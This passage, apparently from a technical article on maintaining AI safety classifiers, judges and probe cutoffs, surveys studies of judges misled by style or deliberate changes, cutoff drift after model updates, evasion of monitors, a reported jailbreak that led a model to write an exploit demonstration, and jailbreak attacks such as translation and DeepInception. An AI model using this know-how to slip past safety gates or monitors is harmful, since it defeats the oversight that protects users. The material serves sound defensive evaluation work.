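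How far a score can usefully be optimised also depends on how much data was used to train it. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't determine the exact relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K reaches about log M, the attainable gain stops growing and further optimisation risks doing harm. Doubling the useful budget therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons.

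They tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest dataset was 500 times the size of the smallest, but √(log M) rises by only about 40% over that range. The fit was very good, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' used a model in place of people, and neither was about safety scores. In a safety gate too, the score being optimised can't show where the peak is. Someone has to label a sample of the outputs that selection or training produces, since labels on ordinary outputs were collected before optimisation began.

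### Judges that style can move

Optimisation can find a scoring model's weak spots even if nobody knows what they are, so measuring their size beforehand helps. Two studies have done this for judges by changing how a reply reads without changing how harmful it is.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had another model rewrite the replies in three styles, and a human annotator agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. They also made deliberate changes intended to mislead the judge, which left the harmful content in place. The table gives the false-negative rate, the share of harmful replies that a judge called safe:

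| Judge | Original replies | Worst of three styles | Worst of three deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

The largest effect of style alone was the HarmBench classifier's rise of 24 percentage points. With 50 harmful replies that is 12 extra misses, so the figure is rough, but it's too large to be an accident of rounding. WildGuard had the best accuracy on the original replies and then missed every harmful one under two of the deliberate changes. Someone who chose a judge by its benchmark accuracy would have picked the one that was easiest to mislead. (The HarmBench classifier looks sturdiest in the last column, but a stronger version of one change raised its false-negative rate to 94%.)

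Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the content more tightly. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and placed fixed texts around them without altering a character of the reply itself. There were nine texts and eight judges. They also ran most judges repeatedly on identical input, to see how often verdicts changed anyway. Here are the worst results for each judge, counting only replies that it had originally got right:

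| Judge | Disagreement on identical reruns | Harmful replies flipped to safe | Refusals flipped to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
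| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

After the researchers corrected for testing nine texts, only the keyword matcher, GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric, and Llama Guard 4 made significantly more errors. DeepSeek's verdicts changed less often than they ordinarily do between repeated runs on the same text, so the changes aren't evidence that style affected it.

Some judges got stricter. Two of the texts each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch 10 harmful replies it had missed, and moved none the other way. Another text did the same for 16 replies with Llama Guard 4, one of the two judges easiest to mislead. The new verdicts were correct, but they changed even though the replies hadn't, so a developer comparing two models with different writing habits would see a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

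Running the judge several times hardly reduces this kind of error. Taking the majority of three GPT-4o-mini verdicts on each altered reply lowered its worst error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the wrong verdict all three times on 11.9% of the harmful replies. Changing the rubric helped far more. A shorter rubric that asked only about specific, usable harmful content cut GPT-4o-mini's worst error rate to 1.7%, even though the general rubric had already told the judge to grade content and not tone.

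Two annotators checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other 10 came from wrong labels in the source data. The replies are from models that were already old, and the general-purpose judges are small or mid-sized, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a current frontier model used as a judge. The spread between judges is more likely to last as a finding. A buyer can't infer one judge's resistance from another's and has to run the test on the judge, rubric and version they will use.

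### Adjusting a system until it passes

Developers can optimize for a score without intending to. Suppose a release requires an attack success rate of at most 3.5%, measured on 500 red-team attempts, and the system's true rate is 5%. The system will pass by luck about 6% of the time. If the developer makes 20 versions, none any better than the original, and tests each on a fresh batch of 500 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 70%. The version that passes is no more likely than the others to pass on another 500 attempts. Reusing the same attempts for every version has a different drawback, because the developer can then fix those particular failures without fixing similar ones.

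The block rate of over 99% reported when Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 raises a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found the technique being blocked, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in the researchers' report.

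The figure shows that Anthropic largely fixed a reported vulnerability in less than three weeks. But Anthropic tested the classifier on the same technique it was built to catch, so the figure can't be read as a catch rate for other techniques, or even for variations on this one. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. It would need to catch about 300 independent attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

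Anthropic says the few responses that aren't blocked don't contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the original leak did little harm, and the 99% figure matters less for security than the circumstances suggested. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

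Anthropic's better argument is that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the cutoff is still in harmless territory. This "safety margin" is the same remedy as moving the running gate's cutoff from 2.326 to 1.326. It works if the margin is wider than the distance people can move a request's score, which Anthropic would have to test with techniques its classifiers haven't seen. A more useful announcement would have given the block rate on new variations written by people outside the classifier team, the number of attempts, and the change in false positives.

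### Keeping the cutoff secret

Hardt and colleagues call keeping a classifier secret "not a robust solution" to these problems, because information about it can leak and outsiders can often learn it from the decisions they see. They leave open that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

Hiding the cutoff of 2.326 would do very little to protect the gate in the running example, because the repeated-attempt calculation requires only that people can see whether a request passed. Hiding the scores does more. Someone who sees a refused request's score fall from 3.3 to 2.9 knows that the last change helped, but they would learn almost nothing from the two refusals alone. It is therefore reasonable for a service to return verdicts without scores, but the case for relying on a secret cutoff to keep the gate safe is weaker.

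Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders who know neither the cutoff nor the error rates have to take the developer's word for both. But a developer can publish its false-positive and true-positive rates, by type of request and number of tries, without publishing the cutoff. It can also let outsiders test the gate, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The company reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. Outside testing like this is better evidence than an internal test alone, but Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates from the government's testing, so readers can't tell what the gate's operating point is.

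The most important thing to keep secret in an audit is the test set, which the auditor should keep from the developers. An auditor who holds back a set of attempts and uses it once, on the final version, avoids the problem of the 20 versions. If the system fails and the developer fixes it, the auditor needs new attempts for the next round, because the developer learns from even a bare "fail" that the system needs more adjusting, and can use a list of the failures to decide what to adjust.

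## Keeping the cutoff valid when models and traffic change

Even a test on fresh, held-back attempts measures only how well a gate worked on the day of the test. The developer may later replace the model that produces the scores but leave the old cutoff in a configuration file, and the requests the gate receives may also change.

If an update lowers every score in the running gate by 1, the error rates change just as they did when everyone reworded their requests. The true-positive rate falls from 75% to about 37%, and the false-positive rate falls too. If the update instead raises every score by 1, the true-positive rate rises to about 95%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. The AUROC stays at 0.983 either way, so a team that checked only the ranking would approve both updates.

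### Frozen probes after a model update

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real updates. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations, set its cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same probe with the same cutoff on the model's successor. They tested 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, which makes 18 tests (the paper calls them cells). In ten tests the gate failed closed (its false-positive rate at least doubled), and in one it failed open (the rate fell by at least half). Here are six of the 18:

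| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat models | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
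| OLMo 2 7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. The AUROC in that test fell by 0.0058, and no other test changed it more in either direction. The last row is close to the running gate with every score lowered by 1. The gate lost half its detections, but the AUROC hardly changed.

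The damage was much more common in the first phase, where eight of nine gates failed closed. In the second phase, two failed closed and one failed open. Most first-phase updates turned a base model, which continues a text, into a chat model. Most second-phase updates replaced one chat model with another or added a step of chat training. But the phases also used different test data and input formats. In the first phase, the chat models received text without the markers that normally set off a user's message. Shire and Kim therefore don't attribute the difference in failures to the kind of update.

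Replacing one chat model with the next is closer to the second phase, where six of nine gates stayed within a factor of two. Even there, whether a gate failed open or closed depended on the probe as well as the update. With a variant of the probe that took its input from only the last position in each prompt, no second-phase gate failed closed and two more failed open.

Even a little extra training can make a cutoff invalid. The researchers also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, for as few as 25 steps. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset. They attribute this to safety training moving harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run on one model, so the sizes are rough, but the cutoff still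 needs checking after a safety patch. Running unchanged weights on a different type of GPU made practically no difference.

An overall rate can also stay about the same while the rate for one kind of request gets worse. The Phi update in the table barely changed the false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts, but the same gate flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

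### Detecting the damage without new labels

A deployer who kept the harmless prompts that set the cutoff can find most of this damage without labelling anything. Shire and Kim showed that two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for their values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for their values after it. The two-moment model moves each old score x to

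x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores cross the old cutoff.

In the running example, suppose an update raises the mean of the harmless scores from 0 to 0.3 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The cutoff is now (2.326 − 0.3)/1.2 = 1.69 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate is about 4.6%. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 2.1%, and the wider spread alone would have raised it to 2.6%.

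The researchers registered their predictions for the second phase in advance. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of cases, while a version that used only the mean did so in 73%. Many of these successes were cases where the rate had changed little. In the 22 cases where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 77% and the mean-only version in 41%. The spread therefore matters as well as the shift in the mean, and about a quarter of these larger changes involved something beyond both.

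The same idea gives a practical check. After the update, the deployer rescores the stored prompts, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and uses a normal curve to estimate the share above the cutoff. The table compares this with other checks on 156 first-phase combinations of update, dataset and layer. "Damaged" means that the gate had failed closed or open:

| Check after the update | Damaged gates flagged | Undamaged gates cleared |
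|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the cutoff | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

A more sensitive ranking check wouldn't solve the problem, because the AUROC went up in six of the ten tests where the gate failed closed. The last check in the table raises an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates, so a team would soon stop investigating its alarms.

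Counting the stored prompts above the cutoff works about as well as the estimate and assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, so it is the natural default. Its errors probably come mostly from the small sample, because with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten lie above the cutoff.

### Resetting the cutoff

If the rate has moved, the deployer can restore it by sorting the stored prompts' new scores and setting the cutoff so that 1% of them lie above it. For the running gate after the downward shift, the new cutoff would be 1.326, and both error rates would return to their old values.

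In all nine first-phase tests, this reset brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Those averages cover a thousand random splits, though, and a real deployer resets the cutoff once. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless samples. If the true rate is p, a sample of n prompts has about np above the cutoff, and that count varies by about 2√(np) either way. To measure the rate to within a fraction r of its value therefore takes about

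n = 4/(r²p).

| Target false-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

By this rule, 1,000 prompts give a margin of about 63% of a 1% target. A single reset could therefore easily leave the true rate at 0.5% or 1.5%, though either is much closer to the target than 15%.

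Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, proposes resetting every possible cutoff at once. At each release, the developer refits a map from raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers who block at 0.5 and send alerts at 0.3 can then keep those settings. On held-out transactions from a credit-card fraud dataset, the false-positive rate was 1.02% against a target of 1%, and 0.1005% against a target of 0.1%. The test covered one detector and did not include a series of releases.

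Neither method restores the true-positive rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table above, a reset gate caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%, and on the second dataset it caught 63%, down from 71%. In the other first-phase tests, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

A check on harmless prompts can miss a loss of detection. Suppose an update leaves the example gate's scores for harmless requests unchanged but lowers the average for harmful requests from 3 to 2.5. The false-positive rate stays at the planned 1%, but the true-positive rate drops from 75% to 57%. The AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.961, too little to trigger an alarm set for a drop of 0.05. Only labelled harmful examples, scored at the cutoff, would reveal the loss, and they need to cover each category of harm. Shire and Kim found that a deliberately altered update could reduce detection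 in one category while both the ranking check and the estimated false-positive rate looked normal. Testing 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed every such case.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic the cutoff was meant for. They need as much protection as the cutoff itself, because anyone who can tamper with them can defeat the reset.

Adjusting the cutoff to flag a constant share of live traffic, instead of using the stored prompts, has the same flaw as setting it by review capacity, because more attacks push the cutoff up. If harmful requests in the running gate rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, holding the flag rate steady would raise the cutoff to about 3.4 and cut the true-positive rate from 75% to about 34%. When Shire and Kim tried the same increase with their probes, detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

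Another, more elaborate repair maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's so that the old probe and cutoff can stay in use. In tests, it preserved the ranking in every case. With one form of the map, however, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 after every update, so a team that uses this repair still has to measure the rate afterwards.

### When the judge is replaced

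An update to a judge can do more than shift or stretch its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open judges on the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, whose flaws human reviewers had already identified. The study isn't about safety, but red-team tests use the same kinds of judge models and rating scales.

They describe a judge's score for an item x as

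s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessments of the item on several criteria, w is the weight it gives each one, and b is a fixed offset. The function g turns the total into the reported score. An update can change z, w, or b.

If only b changes, every item shifts by the same amount on the underlying scale, so their order stays the same. The team can correct this shift in the origin by recalibrating.

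If the weights w change, the ranking of some items changes too. Say a judge rates answers for how specific and how complete their harmful content is. One answer gets 8 for specificity and 4 for completeness, and another gets 5 and 6. The old judge weights the criteria equally and gives the answers overall scores of 6.0 and 5.5. The new judge puts 70% of the weight on completeness and gives them 5.2 and 5.7. With a cutoff of 5.6, the old judge flags only the first answer and the new judge flags only the second. No adjustment to the old overall scores can correct for this, so the items need rescoring.

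If g is flat, the new judge gives different items the same score. Recalibration can't separate these items because it maps equal scores to equal scores. The only fixes are to change how the judge is prompted or not to use it.

Each of the three updates showed mainly one of these failures:

| Judge update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Of which beyond ordinary rerun noise | Main failure |
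|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | Shifted origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | Lost resolution |

Of the models compared, Gemma's average score changed the least between versions, because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. Its new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Switching versions also replaced far more of the top 30% of proposals than rerunning either version would have.

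Mistral's new version, used as a judge, gave 93% of proposals the same score. A cutoff just below that score would pass nearly everything, and one just above it would fail nearly everything. The software reported no errors, and the judge's written reasons were still specific to each proposal. When asked to list defects instead of giving a score, the judge still distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't occur at all on a set of code reviews. A judge that works on one task and prompt may therefore be useless on another, and reading a few of its explanations would give no reason to suspect this.

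The paper proposes an audit of about 200 calls to the judge before anyone relies on a new version. The calls cover a small set of anchors (fixed items of known quality), including clean, flawed and typical ones. The team then works down this list and acts on the first problem it finds:

| Problem | Warning sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half of the scores have one value, or the averages for clean and flawed items are less than 0.3 standard deviations apart | Don't deploy the new judge |
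| Changed order | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either agrees with itself on a rerun | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
| Shifted origin | More than 10% of items change sides at the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The researchers chose these limits after seeing some of their results, so two later model updates were the first real test. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark. Under the audit's rules, these changes required recalibration. On the full pool, scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark, which recalibration reduced to 19%. An update between two DeepSeek models made scores 0.42 standard deviations more lenient on the anchors, so newer judges are evidently not always harsher. Neither update reduced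 resolution.

The anchors gave the right diagnosis for GPT but understated the problem by more than half. For Gemma, they overstated the average shift, giving 0.30 when it was actually 0.11. Anchors are good for identifying the kind of failure, but the team has to rescore a sample of real cases to find out how many real decisions will change.

The first two failures are also harder to separate than the table suggests. On the full pool, all three updates, including Qwen's, changed the order of proposals by more than rerun noise. Recalibration could fix Qwen's average, but a linear map explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had moved. Because individual verdicts are what matter for a gate, I would verify at the cutoff that only the origin moved, even after the audit has found this.

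Other studies also found that each judge upgrade needs to be checked individually. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes of one judge family and successive releases of another. Only one step, from the smallest model to the next, reliably improved accuracy. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. All five version changes shifted how severely the models graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Recalibrating against human-graded essays cut the highest share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

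### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Teams often use a judge to monitor a live product. When the average score drops, either the product has got worse or the judge has got stricter. Rolling back the product is the wrong response if the judge has changed, but wrongly blaming the judge would let a real fault continue.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses human-labelled anchor items to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the product or its traffic. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, because their text never changes. If the gap moves, the judge has changed. If live scores fall while the gap stays the same, the cause is the product or its traffic.

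A common way to check whether the gap has moved is to test the most recent scores after every new observation, at the 5% significance level. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each new test is another chance for a false alarm.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money. To bet that the judge has become harsher, the method multiplies the money after each anchor by

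1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. With five grading criteria and two directions for each, there are ten such bets, so an alarm at 100 units keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 10% or less.

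In one test on chatbot answers, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 live items, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs at the higher rescoring rate.

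A harsher judge is more difficult to handle because it also sets off the alarm on the product. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or within a fixed number of items after it. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the rule identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 items. With too few anchors, the anchor alarm did not go off in time. In one such set-up, the rule attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product, although the judge had caused all 60.

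If the judge and the product change at the same time, the rule identifies only the change in the judge, so the team has to check the product again after fixing the judge. The human labels can also become outdated if the policy they reflect changes.

### The same cutoff on different traffic

A cutoff can fail without any update if the gate starts handling a different kind of case. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that flags breaches of written rules in 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy and the content policies of online platforms. They set the cutoff for a 5% false-positive rate in one domain and applied it to each of the others. The median false-positive rate in the other domains was 7%, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%. With at most 100 compliant test cases per domain, the measured rate could easily rise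 from 5% to 7% by chance, but very rarely to 26%. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943.

Calibration suffered as well, with the expected calibration error rising from 2.3% within a domain to 15.6% across domains.

Gates can also let violations through when the material is unfamiliar. On the same rule-breaking cases, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 but caught only 8% of violations at its shipped cutoff. Resetting the cutoff with labelled cases from the new domain raised its F1 from 0.16 to 0.80.

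Giving the detector the new domain's rules may not help. Deleting the rule from the input left the probe's AUROC at 0.955. Sadhu and colleagues tested Latent Policy Guard, a guard model built to apply whatever policy it receives. When they replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the conduct, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. A team that edits a policy therefore has to test whether the verdicts change with it.

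Gradual changes in traffic are harder to notice than a move to a new domain. If harmful requests in the running gate become ten times as common, flags rise by less than 7%, from 10,074 to about 10,740 per million. The same rise would occur if every score drifted up by only 0.025. Rescoring a fixed set of prompts distinguishes the two causes, because those scores change only if the scoring model or its set-up has changed.

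Monitors designed to detect new attacks may raise an alarm only after attacks make up a large share of traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor attached to Llama Guard 3 raised an alarm in all ten simulated attack campaigns, but in the median campaign, attacks had reached 11.5% of traffic by then. Harmful requests make up 0.01% of traffic in the running gate, so a monitor like this could miss even a hundredfold increase, to 1%.

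### A maintenance routine

The routine starts with pinning versions. The team fixes everything in its inventory of cutoffs, along with the prompt and input format, and changes none of it without a test. A name such as "latest" can't be pinned, which is why OpenAI warns its moderation customers that they may need to recalibrate. A pinned version can also become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew access to one of the judges, and all 12 test calls to it failed. If a team scores its reference items with the old and new versions while both are available, it can still compare them after the old one is gone.

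The reference items should include harmless prompts from the gate's own traffic, harmful examples from every category the gate covers, and, for a judge, human-labeled anchors. The team has to keep the text of each item as well as its old score, so that a new model can be run on the same items. For a 1% false-positive target, 6,400 harmless prompts measure the rate to within about a quarter of its value. About 300 harmful examples measure a true-positive rate of 75% to within five percentage points. As traffic changes, the team adds a new sample and keeps the old one, so that it can tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the requests.

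After every change to the model, prompt, format or policy, the team rescores these items and counts the errors at the existing cutoff, separately for each category of harm and each important group of users. The team also does this on a schedule to catch changes that a provider didn't announce. A small set is enough for a frequent first check on a judge. Rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, though catching the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays.

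If only the false-positive rate has changed, the team resets the cutoff on the harmless prompts and then recounts how many harmful examples it catches. If detection is still too low, no cutoff will meet both targets and the scoring model needs retraining. The maintenance procedure in *Regime-Conditional Verification* tests each candidate repair on items not used in training or calibration, mixed in the same proportions as the traffic that triggered the alarm. Once a repair passes, the team recalibrates the monitor on the new traffic mix and logs the date, the versions, the cutoff and both error counts.

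## Deciding whether a model passes a test graded by another model

Even a judge that hasn't changed since its last check makes mistakes, which matter most when a developer uses its verdicts to decide whether a model passes. A release rule might allow at most 5% of red-team attempts to succeed. Such a rule involves two cutoffs. The grading cutoff turns the judge's score for each answer into a success or a failure, and the pass mark, here 5%, turns the resulting rate into a decision about the model. The pass mark is usually in a policy, where people can argue about it, but the grading cutoff can matter more.

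### How far the grading cutoff moves the result

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The benchmark measures the quality of work, not safety, but it has the same two steps. A judge (GPT-5.4) scores each part of an agent's work from 1 to 5, and a weighted average gives an overall score. The agent passes the task if that score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

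The researchers recalculated the results of 19 agents at other grading cutoffs. The last column of the table applies an invented pass mark, that an agent must complete at least half the tasks, to their figures:

| Grading cutoff | Runs that pass | Rank correlation with the order at 85% | Agents that pass half the tasks, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 0.974 | 11 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 0.979 | 7 |
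| 85% | 31.72% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0.942 | 0 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0.868 | 0 |

At a grading cutoff of 85%, two more agents miss the invented pass mark by a single task. The agents' ranking is much steadier than their pass rates. It hardly changes between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, because every agent loses some passes when the cutoff is stricter. Someone choosing the best agent can therefore mostly ignore the grading cutoff, but a safety gate compares one model's pass rate with a fixed number, so its result depends heavily on the cutoff.

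About a quarter of all runs scored between 80% and 90%. A judge five points stricter or more lenient would therefore change the pass rate about as much as moving the cutoff by five points. Random noise is a smaller problem here. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same work several times, the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

### How accurate judges are on red-team outputs

The judge in *EverydayBench* agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The evidence is much more mixed for judges of red-team outputs.

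The most pessimistic study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), examines distribution shifts, which are differences between the outputs used to validate a judge and the outputs it later grades. Attacks can distort a model's output (attack shift), models have different writing styles (model shift), and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others (data shift). The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and collected 6,642 human labels.

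The researchers then built a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, four judges did little better than that. For harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different cutoff wouldn't have fixed this. On the Llama outputs, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

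Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 400 human-labelled answers and found it was right 88.3% of the time. The paper compared six evaluators, meaning judges together with their instructions and scoring rules. HarmBench has its own classifier, but the other five ran on the same model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified not to refuse, so that differences between them would come from the method. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It was right on 92.3% of those 400 answers and 95.2% of another 330. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, was right on 89.5% and 93.0%.

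Accuracy overstates how well an evaluator performs on the set of 330 answers, because only 73 of them were successful jailbreaks. An evaluator that called every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's evaluator was right 85.5% of the time. Its published precision and F1 imply that it missed about 18 of the 73 successes and counted about 30 failed attempts as successes. It would have given an attack success rate of about 26%, close to the true rate of 22% only because many of the errors cancel out. JADES missed about 6 successes and counted about 10 failed attempts as successes.

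One classifier was right 88% of the time in one study and about half the time in another. Much of this difference is probably due to which outputs people labelled. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that a version of StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. This removed the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and kept that version's false alarms. If other judges tend to make the same mistakes, they will do badly on this set even if they are right about most outputs. The researchers did find that the judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request and were wrong.

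The missing refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Mu's set of 330 had none either. But all of Mu's answers came from GPT-4o mini, while the other study used outputs from models as small as 1 billion parameters, and one attack sampled up to 10,000 outputs per request. Mu's results may also make the evaluators look somewhat better than they are, because each of the two datasets came from the developers of one of the evaluators, and its labels may reflect that evaluator's definition of success.

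The studies also seem to disagree about StrongREJECT. In one, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs it had flagged to be harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78% next to that count, but the two percentages appear to be swapped. Even a fairly good judge could do this poorly if few outputs are harmful. For example, if 1.5% of all outputs are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, about 22% of its flags are right. Most attempts in the study failed, so a low rate of harmful outputs is plausible. The two studies also used different versions of StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned scorer in one and written instructions for a general model in the other.

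Mu's figures are therefore the better guide to a test that collects one coherent answer per request, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* is more relevant when an attack generates many outputs and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Best-of-N, an attack of this kind, had the highest success rate in one of the study's comparisons but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

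### Three evaluators, three success rates

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They judged the results in three ways. A keyword matcher counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, a fine-tuned classifier gave each answer a risk score, and Qwen3-30B followed StrongREJECT's written instructions. The table gives the attack success rates for three of the attacks:

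| Attack | Keyword matcher | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight attacks under two evaluators and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

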